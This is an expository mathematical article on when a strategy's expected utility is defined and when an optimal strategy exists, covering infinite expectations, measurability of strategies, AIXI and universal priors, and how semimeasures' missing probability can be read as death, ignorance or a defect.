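# Expected utility over strategies: when it is defined, and when a best strategy exists

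## What it means for a strategy to have an expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and each option a probability distribution over outcomes. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, credit Frank Ramsey (1931) and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1947) with formalizing the idea. They add that the probabilities come from the agent's own beliefs, so rationality in this sense does not require omniscience.

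In textbooks the options tend to be single bets. An agent that acts over and over, and learns as it goes, chooses among strategies: rules that give its action after anything that might have happened up to then. The expected utility of a strategy is an average over entire courses of events, which may have no end, and two things that hold trivially for a handful of bets can then fail. A strategy may have no expected utility at all. Or every strategy may have one while none has the highest. (Computing power is a separate matter. Russell and Subramanian argue that perfectly rational agents do not exist in non-trivial environments, because working out the best action takes time. The failures here would trouble even an agent that computed everything instantly.)

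### Histories, environments and the prior

The usual formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act by trial and error. In Leike's version (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016), time runs in steps, and at each step the agent takes an action and then receives a percept. The percept is whatever reaches the agent from outside in that step, such as a camera image, an opponent's move or a payment. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. A strategy, or policy in reinforcement learning, gives the agent's next action after every possible history, or a probability for each possible action if the agent randomises.

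A strategy specifies an action for every possible history, so even tiny problems have many strategies. With two actions and two percepts, an agent that acts three times has 21 possible histories after which it must choose an action, and so has 2²¹, or about two million, deterministic strategies. Many of these differ only in what they do after histories that the agent's own earlier actions rule out, and these differences don't affect expected utility.

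Since the agent does not know which environment it is in, it starts with a prior, a probability distribution over environments. It also has a utility function, which assigns a real number to each complete history. In reinforcement learning, that number is normally a sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead let utility depend on the history in more or less any way, which is closer to what decision theorists mean by "utility".

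The prior alone does not give a history a probability. An environment takes the agent's actions as inputs and contains no probabilities for them; the strategy has to supply those. Put the two together and everything is fixed. For a history h of finite length,

P(h) = Σ_ν w(ν) Π_k [ π(aₖ | hₖ) × ν(eₖ | hₖ, aₖ) ]

where w(ν) is the prior weight of environment ν, π is the strategy, aₖ and eₖ are the action and percept of step k, and hₖ is the history before that step. In words: within each environment, multiply the probabilities of all the actions and percepts along the way, then average the results over environments by their prior weights. A different strategy gives a different distribution over histories, although the prior has not changed. The expected utility of the strategy is the average of the utility function over that distribution.

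### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose an agent acts twice, and its utility is the sum of the two payments it receives. The safe action always pays 0.5. The risky action pays 1 in environment A and 0 in environment B, and the prior gives A probability 0.4. The agent has only six meaningfully different strategies.

| First action | Second action | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
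| safe | safe | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| safe | risky | 0.5 + 0.4 | 0.9 |
| risky | risky, whatever happened | 0.4 × 2 | 0.8 |
| risky | safe, whatever happened | 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.9 |
| risky | risky after a 1, safe after a 0 | 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 | 1.1 |
| risky | safe after a 1, risky after a 0 | 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.6 |

The strategy "try risky once, then follow the result" has the highest expected utility, 1.1. Its first action has a lower expected utility on its own (0.4 against 0.5), but the second step more than makes up the loss, because a 0.4 chance of collecting 1 instead of 0.5 adds 0.2. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in far more general agents. An exploratory action has a high expected reward exactly when the information is likely to be useful, so the agent needs no separate bonus for novelty, and it stops exploring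 once it is certain enough.

With two steps, the experiment is worthwhile if A has a probability above 1/3, and with n steps if it has a probability above 1/(n + 1). Below that threshold "always safe" is the best strategy, and an agent that follows it never finds out which environment it is in. Leike makes the general point that Bayesian agents explore when their prior makes it worthwhile, but do not explore every environment completely. An agent can therefore maximise expected utility correctly and still stay wrong for ever about an action it never takes.

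### Learning is already in the strategy

The strategies whose second action depends on the first result already account for how an agent revises its beliefs as it learns, even though the table doesn't mention revised beliefs. A noisier version of the example shows this more clearly. Suppose the risky action yields 1 with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and 0 otherwise. The first try then yields 1 with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. An agent that gets 1 updates by Bayes' rule (the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) and now gives A a probability of 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. Given those revised beliefs, a second try yields 1 with probability of about 0.79.

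Valued from the start, the chance of a second payoff after a first contributes 0.42 × 0.79, or about 0.33, to the strategy's expected utility. This is the prior probability that the risky action pays twice, 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.33, so we can get it from the distribution over histories without working out a revised belief. "Try risky once, then follow the result" has an expected utility of 0.42 + 0.33 + 0.58 × 0.5 = 1.04, still higher than that of "always safe".

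Leike states that, after any history with positive probability, the value of continuing with a strategy is the average of its values in the different environments, weighted by the agent's revised beliefs, and that an agent maximising this average arrives at the plan it already had for that history. This requires that the agent's valuation of a later reward does not change as time passes, which is always the case with a single utility function over complete histories. Accordingly, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, writes the expected utility of a strategy as a conditional expectation given the actions and percepts so far. Before the first step there is nothing to condition on, so the formula gives the value of the whole strategy. The agent could therefore, in principle, choose a strategy at the outset and never deliberate again.

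### Gains, losses and the four cases

With finitely many possible histories, the average is an ordinary sum and always exists. With infinitely many, the sum may grow without limit, or its value may depend on the order of the terms. Possible histories come in no particular order, so in the second case adding up the terms does not define a single value.

Probability theory avoids this problem by adding gains and losses separately. The gain part of a utility is the utility itself if positive and 0 otherwise; the loss part is the utility's absolute value if negative and 0 otherwise. Neither part is negative, so the order of adding makes no difference, and the average of each always exists, as a finite number or plus infinity. The expectation is the average gain minus the average loss, which is defined unless both are infinite.

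| Average gain | Average loss | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| finite | finite | finite |
| infinite | finite | plus infinity |
| finite | infinite | minus infinity |
| infinite | infinite | undefined |

Moving the zero of the utility scale does not change which row a strategy is in, because moving the zero by some amount changes the average gain and the average loss by no more than that amount.

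The classic example of an infinite expectation is the St Petersburg gamble. In a letter of 9 September 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli asked Pierre Rémond de Montmort what a player could expect from someone who rolls a die until a 6 comes up and pays out coins in the progression 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, …. His cousin Daniel took up the problem in a 1738 paper, and the gamble is named after the journal of the St Petersburg academy that published it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. In the modern version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the agent receives 2ⁿ if this takes n tosses. This has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each possible value of n contributes exactly 1 to the average gain. Since there are no losses, the expectation is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is plus infinity, although every prize the agent could receive is finite. The prizes here are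 amounts of utility, not money, so the expectation is infinite even if money matters less to the rich.

If the signs alternate, the agent gains 2ⁿ when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ when n is even. The average gain and the average loss are then both 1 + 1 + 1 + …, so the gamble falls in the bottom row. Adding the terms in order of tosses doesn't give it a value, because the running total alternates between 1 and 0. Other orders that also use every term exactly once give different results. The total grows without bound if we take two gains for every loss, and falls without bound if we take two losses for every gain.

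The expectation can be undefined even when the running total settles. *Vexing Expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) describes the Pasadena game, where the payoffs also alternate in sign but grow a little more slowly (2ⁿ/n). If the terms are added in order of tosses, their sum approaches about 0.69. If they are rearranged, it can approach any number, or plus or minus infinity. The average gain and average loss are both infinite here too, so the expectation is undefined under the definition, and 0.69 has no special status.

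### One small chance is enough

Such gambles matter even to an agent that doesn't seek them out, because any chance of one, however small, leaves a strategy without an expected utility. Suppose a strategy leads to some ordinary result with probability 1 − ε and to the alternating gamble with probability ε. For any ε above zero, its average gain is at least ε times infinity, which is infinite, and its average loss is infinite for the same reason. This holds whether ε is a half or one in a trillion, and however good the ordinary result is.

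In the two-step example, suppose the prior gives a trillionth of its probability to an environment C, where the safe action still yields 0.5 but the first use of the risky action sets off the alternating gamble. "Always safe" still has an expected utility of 1.0, but "try risky once, then follow the result", which had 1.1, now has no expected utility. The agent cannot conclude that "always safe" is now the better strategy, because an undefined expected utility cannot be compared with 1.0. If the first use of either action in C sets off the gamble, no strategy has an expected utility.

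Ordinary St Petersburg gambles cause a different problem. A tiny chance of one gives a strategy an expected utility of plus infinity, so two strategies that both include that chance have the same expected utility, even if one is better in every other respect. If a strategy has a small chance of a St Petersburg gamble and a small chance of its mirror image, in which all the prizes are losses, its expected utility is undefined, although each gamble alone has an infinite expectation.

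Expected utility can be infinite even when no environment involves chance, such as a coin toss. Suppose the prior gives probability 2⁻ⁿ to environment number n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and that environment n always yields utility 2ⁿ, whatever the agent does. Each environment is predictable and yields finite utility, but the agent is uncertain which one it is in. Each environment adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the agent's expected utility, which is therefore infinite under every strategy.

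### The universal prior and AIXI

A prior that covers more environments is more likely to contain such a pattern. The broadest priors in common use are universal priors, which give positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every environment that a computer program could simulate, and usually give more to simpler ones. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 work on prediction. In the standard form, an environment's weight is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. An environment with a 10-bit program gets 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so there are many universal priors. Translating a program from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, though that number can be large.

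AIXI is the agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000 by combining this prior with the rule of maximising expected reward. It is a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly. Genewein and colleagues specify that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same prior, though it does not get the highest reward in every environment.

That claim presupposes that the expected rewards exist. Leike ensures this by assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights discounting later rewards have a finite sum, so the discounted total is bounded and its expectation is finite. He also assumes that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, and together these assumptions guarantee that an optimal strategy exists. He notes that with unbounded rewards the total may diverge, and defining an optimal action is no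 longer straightforward. The shrinking weights of a universal prior do little to keep expected utility finite when utility is unbounded, because de Blanc proved that for a wide class of unbounded utility functions, no strategy has a finite expected utility under such a prior.

### Three requirements

Choosing the strategy with the highest expected utility thus rests on three separate requirements.

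- **The utility obtained must be measurable.** For every number b, the event "utility exceeds b" must have a probability under the strategy. Without this there is nothing to average. A utility function can fail here even if all its values lie between 0 and 1.
- **It must be integrable.** The average gain and the average loss must both be finite. This excludes infinite expectations along with undefined ones, because plus infinity is a legitimate value of the expectation but a poor guide to choice.
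- **Some strategy must attain the maximum.** Every strategy may have a finite expected utility and still there may be no best one, for instance if the agent always gains a little by waiting one step longer.

Bounding the utility function settles integrability and leaves the other two requirements open.

The main philosophical dispute is over what to give up when utility is not integrable. One view is that utility must be bounded, so no rational agent could assign the utilities that a St Petersburg gamble with prizes in utility requires. A second view allows unbounded utility but holds that a reasonable prior must make enormous utilities improbable enough for the sums to converge, even if that means giving some conceivable environments zero probability.

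## When every strategy can be given a probability distribution over histories

The product formula for P(h) gives a probability to every finite history. But utility is defined on complete histories, which may never end, so expected utility also requires probabilities for events that no finite history can confirm or rule out, such as "the agent receives infinitely many payments". Whether a strategy has such probabilities, and whether they are unique, depends mostly on how many different percepts the agent could receive.

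### Countably many percepts

Suppose the agent has countably many possible actions and percepts at each step, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3, …. There are then countably many histories of each finite length, and so countably many finite histories in all. In this case a strategy can be any rule, because the probability of an event such as "the third action is a" is the sum of the probabilities of the countably many finite histories it covers. Bertsekas (2012) likewise notes in *Measure Theoretic Issues in Dynamic Programming* that sums replace integrals here, so strategies need not be restricted.

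Extending probabilities from finite to infinite histories requires a theorem, which Cassius Ionescu-Tulcea proved in 1949. Suppose that every finite history has a probability distribution over the next item, and that the probability of any measurable set of next items is a measurable function of the history. Then exactly one countably additive probability distribution over infinite histories agrees with all the step-by-step probabilities. Countable additivity means that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. When there are countably many finite histories, the measurability condition holds automatically.

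The hard part of the proof is showing that countable additivity still holds over infinitely many steps. Take events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, each inside the one before, where the first n items of the history settle whether Aₙ happens. The claim to prove is that if no infinite history belongs to all of these events, their probabilities shrink to 0. Suppose instead that the probabilities stay above some positive number. The probability of Aₙ is an average over the possible first items, so after at least one first item the probabilities must also stay above some positive number, or else the average would shrink to 0. The same reasoning gives a second item, a third, and so on. The infinite history made of these items belongs to every Aₙ, because its first n items settle whether Aₙ happens and leave Aₙ with a probability above 0, so Aₙ must happen. A standard extension theorem, due to Constantin Carathéodory,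 then gives unique probabilities to all the more complicated events. Wyeth and Hutter apply this theorem to agents with finitely many actions and percepts, starting from cylinder sets, each of which contains all infinite histories with a given beginning.

In the countable case, then, every strategy can be given a probability distribution over histories. A utility function may still be non-measurable, because even two possible percepts per step produce uncountably many infinite histories. A discounted sum of rewards is measurable, since it is the limit of partial sums that each depend only on a finite history.

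### A strategy without an expected utility

Continuous percepts are common in practice. Light (2023), in *The Principle of Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, mentions standard models of inventory, saving and pricing with continuous states, and adds that major textbooks typically assume finitely or countably many states to avoid the problems that continuous states cause.

Suppose that the percept is a random number with a uniform distribution on [0,1]. The agent then says "yes" or "no", and its utility is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The uniform distribution cannot assign a probability to every subset of [0,1]. To construct a subset without one, put two numbers in the same group if their difference is rational, and let V contain one number from each group. Now shift V by every rational number from 0 up to but not including 1, subtracting 1 from any result that is 1 or more. This gives a countably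 infinite collection of copies of V, which don't overlap and together cover the whole interval except the endpoint 1. Shifting doesn't change length, so all the copies must have the same probability. If that probability is 0, the total is 0, and if it is positive, the total is infinite. The total has to be 1, so V cannot be assigned a probability.

The strategy "say yes exactly when the percept is in V" has no expected utility, because its expected utility would be the probability of V, which is undefined. This happens even though utility is always between 0 and 1 and the environment is ordinary. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem doesn't apply, because the probability of "yes" is 1 on V and 0 elsewhere, which is not a measurable function of the percept.

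An agent can't maximise expected utility over all strategies if some of them have no expected utility. This is true even though "always yes" has an expected utility of 1, the best possible, and even though nobody can write V down (its existence depends on the axiom of choice, which permits infinitely many picks without a rule for making them). The agent has to exclude some strategies or change what counts as an expectation. If it excludes some, it would want to know that it hasn't excluded any good ones.

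One way to change the expectation is to use an outer integral, which assigns a value to a non-measurable function using the measurable functions that lie above it. Every strategy then gets a value, but the values are not always additive. "Yes on V" gets a positive value and "yes off V" gets 1, so their values sum to more than 1, even though exactly one of the two strategies outputs "yes" after any percept. In *Mathematical Issues in Dynamic Programming*, an exposition of their 1978 book, Bertsekas and Shreve report that the basic results about optimal strategies still hold with outer integrals. They prefer to restrict strategies, partly because two natural definitions of the outer integral can give the same strategy different values.

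### Borel strategies

The obvious restriction is to Borel measurable strategies. The Borel sets are the sets built from intervals by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. A strategy is Borel measurable if, for every Borel set of actions, the histories after which it takes an action in that set form a Borel set. If the environment is Borel measurable as well, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem gives each of these strategies a unique distribution over histories. The restriction excludes "yes on V" but allows ordinary rules such as "yes above 0.7".

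David Blackwell took this approach in "Discounted Dynamic Programming" (1965). Dynamic programming works backwards from the best last action to the best one before it, and Blackwell found that it can produce functions that aren't Borel measurable. In his example, as Light restates it, the percept s and the action a are both numbers in [0,1], and the agent gets 1 if the point (s, a) lies in a certain Borel subset B of the unit square, and 0 otherwise. After percept s, the most the agent can get is 1 if some action puts the point in B, and 0 if none does. The percepts for which some action succeeds form a set E, the projection of B onto the s-axis. For some choices of B, E is not a Borel set, because it is a union of uncountably many sets (one for each action) and the Borel sets are closed only under countable unions. The optimal value is 1 on E and 0 elsewhere, so in those cases it is not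 a Borel measurable function of the percept.

It follows that no Borel strategy, even a randomised one, comes within, say, 0.4 of the best possible result after every percept. The percepts after which a deterministic Borel strategy gets 1 form a Borel set inside E. Since E is not Borel, this set can't be the whole of E, so after some percept in E the strategy gets 0 when another action would get 1. For a randomised Borel strategy, the percepts after which the expected result is more than 1/2 also form a Borel set inside E, so after some percept in E the expected result is 1/2 or less. Burgess and Maitra (1992), in *Nonexistence of measurable optimal selections*, constructed a one-step problem in which every state has an optimal action but no Borel rule picks an optimal action at every state.

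An agent that only cares about expected utility from one fixed starting point loses nothing by being restricted to Borel strategies. Bertsekas and Shreve show that, for any probability distribution over percepts, some Borel rule comes within ε of the best possible result except on a set of percepts with probability zero. In Blackwell's example, Borel strategies can therefore come arbitrarily close to an expected utility equal to the probability of E, which exists even though E isn't Borel. An agent does lose something if it wants a strategy that does well after every percept, or one that does well whatever the distribution. Such a strategy is reasonable to want here, since under a uniform distribution every single percept has probability zero, including the one the agent is about to get.

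Many problems don't have this difficulty. Light lists conditions under which a Borel strategy attains the optimal value at every state. In one set of conditions, rewards are bounded, the available actions form a compact set (an interval must include its endpoints), and rewards, transition probabilities and the set of available actions all vary continuously.

### Universally measurable strategies

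Another approach is to allow more strategies. A set is universally measurable if, for every probability distribution, it differs from some Borel set only by points inside a set of probability zero. Such a set has a probability under every distribution, even if it is not Borel. The shadow of a Borel set, called an analytic set, is always universally measurable, so Blackwell's E is too. This approach is useful because, by a theorem Bertsekas states, under a condition on the payoffs some universally measurable rule takes a best action wherever one exists and comes within ε of the best elsewhere, provided that the best possible value is finite.

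There is a class in between, which consists of the strategies that are measurable with respect to analytic sets and whatever one can build from them by complements and countable unions. Blackwell, Freedman and Orkin (1974), in *The optimal reward operator in dynamic programming*, proved that such strategies can come within ε of the optimum in problems with any finite number of moves. The trouble with this class is that a strategy over several steps feeds the result of one rule into another, and combining two rules from the class can produce a rule outside it. Universally measurable rules don't have this defect. For problems with finitely many steps, the results that Bertsekas and Shreve give come to this:

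| Strategies allowed | Within ε of the optimum | Exactly optimal, if each stage has a best action |
|---|---|---|
| Borel | except at starting states with total probability zero | except at starting states with total probability zero |
| Measurable with respect to analytic sets | at every starting state | apparently nothing stronger than for Borel strategies |
| Universally measurable | at every starting state | at every starting state |

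This approach requires that, for every number c, the set of state-action pairs with a payoff above c be analytic. The complement of an analytic set need not be analytic, so a utility function can meet this condition while its negative does not. For instance, the condition allows a payoff of 1 on E but may rule out a penalty of 1 on E.

"Yes on V" is still excluded, because V has no probability under the uniform distribution. This exclusion is much easier to defend than excluding all non-Borel strategies. In a one-step problem that meets the condition, some universally measurable strategy comes within ε of the best any action could achieve after each percept, so no strategy outside the class can beat it by more than ε after any percept.

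### Choosing a strategy at random

An agent sometimes also needs a probability distribution over strategies, because it picks its own strategy at random or doesn't know which one an opponent follows. To average over strategies and percepts together, the action f(x) that strategy f takes after percept x has to be a measurable function of the pair (f, x). Aumann (1961), in *Borel Structures for Function Spaces*, proved that it can't be if percepts are numbers in [0,1] and f can be any Borel strategy, even if one declares every set of strategies measurable.

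The proof is simplest for strategies that output only "yes" or "no". Borel sets differ in how many rounds of complements and countable unions it takes to build them from intervals. The rounds can continue past every finite number (after rounds 1, 2, 3, … comes a round that combines all their results, and so on). Each Borel set takes some countable number of rounds, but no single countable number is enough for all of them. If the pairs (f, x) for which f outputs "yes" on x formed a measurable set, that set would also take some countable number of rounds to build, starting from rectangles that pair a set of strategies with a set of percepts. For any fixed f, the same construction would produce the set of percepts on which f outputs "yes", within a number of rounds that doesn't depend on f. But every Borel set is the "yes" set of some strategy, so one countable number of rounds would be enough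 for all Borel sets, which is false.

Aumann also showed that a smaller collection of strategies works exactly when there is a fixed countable limit on the complexity of its members. The collection of strategies that output "yes" on an open set meets this condition, as does the collection of all continuous functions from percepts to actions. With countably many histories, the collection of all strategies meets it, so this difficulty, too, arises only in the continuous case.

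An agent can still randomise separately at each step, with a probability for each action after each history, because the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem covers this case. In a 1964 paper on infinite games, Aumann showed how to randomise over whole strategies without a distribution over the space of strategies. He described the random choice of strategy as a single measurable function of the percept and the result of a random device.

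### Giving up countable additivity

The argument that V has no probability relies on adding the probabilities of infinitely many copies of V. If probabilities only have to add up for finitely many exclusive events, each copy can have probability 0 while the whole interval has probability 1, so there is no contradiction. The uniform distribution can be extended to a finitely additive distribution that gives every subset of [0,1] a probability.

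Every bounded utility then has an expectation under every strategy. Suppose utility lies between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 100 bands of equal width. The event that utility falls in a given band always has a probability. Multiplying each band's lower end by its probability and adding the results gives a lower bound on the expectation, and doing the same with the upper ends gives an upper bound. The two bounds differ by 0.01, and using narrower bands shrinks the gap toward zero, leaving only one possible value for the expectation.

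Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage developed a theory of strategies on this basis in *How to Gamble If You Must* (1965). A gambler with a given fortune chooses among the gambles available at that fortune, each of which is a finitely additive distribution over the next fortune. A strategy is any function, measurable or not, that names an available gamble after every possible sequence of fortunes. Sudderth (1969), in *Some Results on Measurability in Gambling Problems*, compared the best return over measurable strategies with the best return over all strategies. *The adequacy of universal strategies in analytic gambling problems* (1991) shows that measurable strategies are enough to maximise the gambler's return if and only if the optimal return is a measurable function of the fortune. When the optimal return is measurable, finite additivity gives more strategies an expected utility but doesn't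 raise the optimal return.

Savage's general theory of choice, from 1954, is equally broad. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, describe its acts as functions from states of the world to consequences, and its events as subsets of the states. A strategy determines a consequence for each state, so "yes on V" is an act, and the agent has to rank it against all the others. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, considers this breadth a weakness. He argues that if there are infinitely many states, it is hardly plausible that anyone has complete preferences over all such functions, and that the same breadth helps force utility to be bounded.

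A more concrete problem is that step-by-step probabilities no longer determine the probabilities of all other events. One finitely additive extension of the uniform distribution can give V probability 0, but for a suitably chosen V, other extensions give every other value up to 1. "Yes on V" then has an expected utility, but the agent could have picked almost any number for it. This also happens with much less contrived events. Suppose a fair coin is tossed forever, and utility is 1 if heads comes up infinitely often and 0 otherwise. Countable additivity fixes the expected utility at 1. Finite additivity alone allows any value from 0 to 1, because no finite run of tosses determines whether heads will keep coming up. The existence half of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem still holds, but the uniqueness half fails. In addition, a learning agent's probability for an event need no longer be the average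 of the probabilities it expects to have after the next percept.

Pawitan and Lee don't consider the difference between finite and countable additivity a serious issue for subjective probability. They cite a 1999 proof by Jon Williamson that coherent betting leads to countable additivity if only a finite amount of money changes hands. That may well be a good reason to accept countable additivity, but an agent that accepts it and thinks the percept is uniform on [0,1] again has no probability for V, so it has to restrict its strategies.

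## Beliefs whose probabilities add up to less than one

With finitely many actions and percepts, every strategy has a probability distribution over histories if each environment's probabilities for the next percept add up to one. Under a universal prior they add up to less than one, because the prior averages over programs and some programs stop producing percepts. A program might halt after three percepts, or run for ever without producing a fourth. Either way, it adds to the probability of the history it has produced, but not to that of any longer history.

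The result is a semimeasure, a function ν that assigns 1 to the empty history and gives each finite history at least as much probability as all its one-step continuations together. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) point out in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* that a universal prior over sequences of bits always gives a history strictly more probability than its continuations together.

The two continuations of a history can together have almost none of its probability. Lattimore and his co-authors include a proof of this known result, which goes roughly as follows. Fix a number n and start from the empty history. Whenever one of the two continuations turns out to have a probability above 2⁻ⁿ, move to the other one. Each move leaves behind more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so the moves must end at some history z, both of whose continuations have probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A program can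 find z from n alone, and describing n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits, so the probability of z is at least of the order of 1/n². For large n, this is much larger than the combined probability of its two continuations.

### Why the stopping programs have to stay

No algorithm can tell which programs stop, as Wyeth and Hutter explain, so no algorithm can carry out the obvious remedy of deleting them. This matters because an algorithm should at least be able to approximate a universal prior from below, by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight as its output appears. The estimates rise towards the true probability, although nobody can tell how close they are at any given time.

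No universal prior that an algorithm can approximate from below has probabilities that add up to one. If they did, 1 minus the lower estimates for all other histories of the same length would be an upper estimate for a given history, so the algorithm could compute every probability to any accuracy. It could then build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a percept with a conditional probability below 2/3. The first n percepts of this sequence would have a probability below (2/3)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. But a universal prior must give all beginnings of a computable sequence probabilities above some fixed positive number, so this is a contradiction.

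Semimeasures avoid the contradiction. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), the class of semimeasures that an algorithm can approximate from below contains universal members. Each of these gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that any other member gives it. Universality and approximability are therefore compatible, but the probabilities then add up to less than one.

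### Moving the missing probability onto finite histories

An expectation needs weights that add up to one, and here the weights on infinite histories don't. Wyeth and Hutter's solution is to count finite histories as possible outcomes too. For each finite history x, let

P(x) = ν(x) − Σₐ ν(xa)

where xa runs over the one-step continuations of x. P(x) is the probability that x is the entire history. They prove, with Carathéodory's theorem, that exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite histories fits this interpretation, so that ν(x) is the total probability of x and of everything that begins with x.

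Their simple example has two percepts, 0 and 1, and gives every non-empty history of length n the probability 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. The histories "0" and "1" each have probability 1/4, so half the probability is missing at the start, and no more is lost after that. P therefore gives 1/2 to the empty history and spreads the other 1/2 uniformly over the infinite histories.

Wyeth and Hutter then extend ν itself to sets of infinite histories. A set's value is the probability P gives it, plus the missing probability of each finite history whose continuations all lie in the set. In the example, the set of all infinite histories gets 1, while the set of those that begin with 0 and the set of those that begin with 1 get only 1/4 each, because the missing half counts only toward the full set.

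An agent's strategy and its beliefs about the environment combine into a semimeasure in the same way, so each strategy gives a distribution P over finite and infinite histories. Computing an expected utility from P also requires assigning utilities to finite histories, and those utilities depend on what the missing probability means.

### The missing probability as death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the probability that no percept arrives. An agent chooses each action in response to the latest percept, so without one it never acts again. They call this the agent's death, and the missing probability its estimate of the chance of dying. The interpretation is quite general, since any sequence of death probabilities corresponds to some semimeasure. They also prove that, for an agent that maximises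 discounted reward, this kind of death is equivalent to another natural definition, entering a state with reward 0 for ever. The agent therefore needs no explicit concept of death to take it into account.

Because of the implicit zero, subtracting a constant from every reward can change whether the agent chooses to die. Suppose one action ends the history at once and another yields a reward of 0.3 at every step, with discount weights that add up to 1. The agent compares 0 with 0.3 and stays alive. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, the agent compares 0 with −0.7 and chooses to die. Martin and his co-authors prove more generally that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are non-negative and any alternative has positive value, and seeks certain death if rewards are negative.

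Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which strategy is best, because it lowers the utility of every history by the same amount. It matters here because a history that ends after three steps loses only three discounted copies of the constant, while an infinite history loses the full discounted sum. The agent's designer can avoid this by assigning explicit utilities to finite histories and subtracting the same amount from every utility, but must then choose what utility to give death.

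An older definition of AIXI's value handles endings even more oddly, because it counts rewards only in histories that never end, as Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI*. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives a tiny reward and then zero reward for ever. The second action has the higher value under the older definition, because the reward of 1 doesn't count. Their replacement counts every reward the agent receives before the end, which is also how rewards count when the ending is treated as a zero-reward state.

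It is unclear whether the missing probability has much to do with the real chance of dying. Suppose an agent divides its belief between an environment that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step and an otherwise identical one that is safe. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the deadly environment by 0.9, so after 50 steps they have fallen to about 0.005 of their initial value. The agent can never observe its own death, the only event that would raise those odds. Martin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the environment, AIXI's estimate of the chance of death falls to zero along the history it lives through, whatever the true chance is. It may still believe that a cliff is deadly if it never jumps. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a chance of death. On its face, it measures how often programs stop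 producing output, which has no obvious connection to anything that happens to the agent.

### The missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter propose that the agent has no opinion about where the missing probability belongs. A program that stops producing output after x makes no prediction about what follows x, which is different from predicting that nothing follows. The agent's beliefs then amount to the set of all probability distributions over infinite histories that give every event at least as much probability as ν does. These distributions differ in how they divide each missing amount P(x) among the continuations of x.

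The theory of randomness independently supports treating a semimeasure this way. In *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond*, Canel (2026) uses a semimeasure to represent a family of probability distributions that it bounds from below. He uses it to test whether a sequence looks random, so his work supports interpreting a semimeasure as a set of distributions, but not any particular rule for making decisions with that set.

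The rule that Wyeth and Hutter examine is the Choquet integral, introduced by Gustave Choquet in 1954. For a utility function u with no negative values, it is

∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

For an ordinary probability distribution, the Choquet integral equals the expectation. For a semimeasure, the missing probability at x counts towards "utility is at least b" only if every continuation of x has utility at least b. When utility is bounded, the Choquet integral is therefore the lowest expected utility among the compatible distributions. In the simple example, if utility is 1 when the first percept is 1 and 0 otherwise, expected utility can be anything from 1/4 to 3/4 under the compatible distributions, and the Choquet integral is 1/4. It is also 1/4 if the utilities are reversed, so that the agent prefers a first percept of 0.

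Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral equals an ordinary expectation under P in which each finite history has the utility of its worst continuation (strictly, the greatest lower bound over continuations). An agent that maximises the integral therefore still maximises expected utility, but over a larger set of outcomes. If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation yields 0 for ever, and the integral equals the standard value that counts all rewards received before the end. In that case, the same strategies are best under the death reading and the ignorance reading.

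The death and ignorance readings give different results when the lowest possible reward isn't 0. The ignorance reading has the advantage that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of strategies, because it adds the same total to every infinite history and so to every Choquet integral. The death reading is more flexible because it can give a finite history any utility, while the Choquet integral always uses the utility of that history's worst continuation.

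### The missing probability as a defect

One can also regard the missing probability as a fault in the predictor and repair it. Ray Solomonoff's own method was to rescale at every step, so that the probability of percept a after history x becomes

ν(xa) / Σ_b ν(xb)

These probabilities add up to one, so each strategy has an ordinary distribution over infinite histories and an ordinary expected utility.

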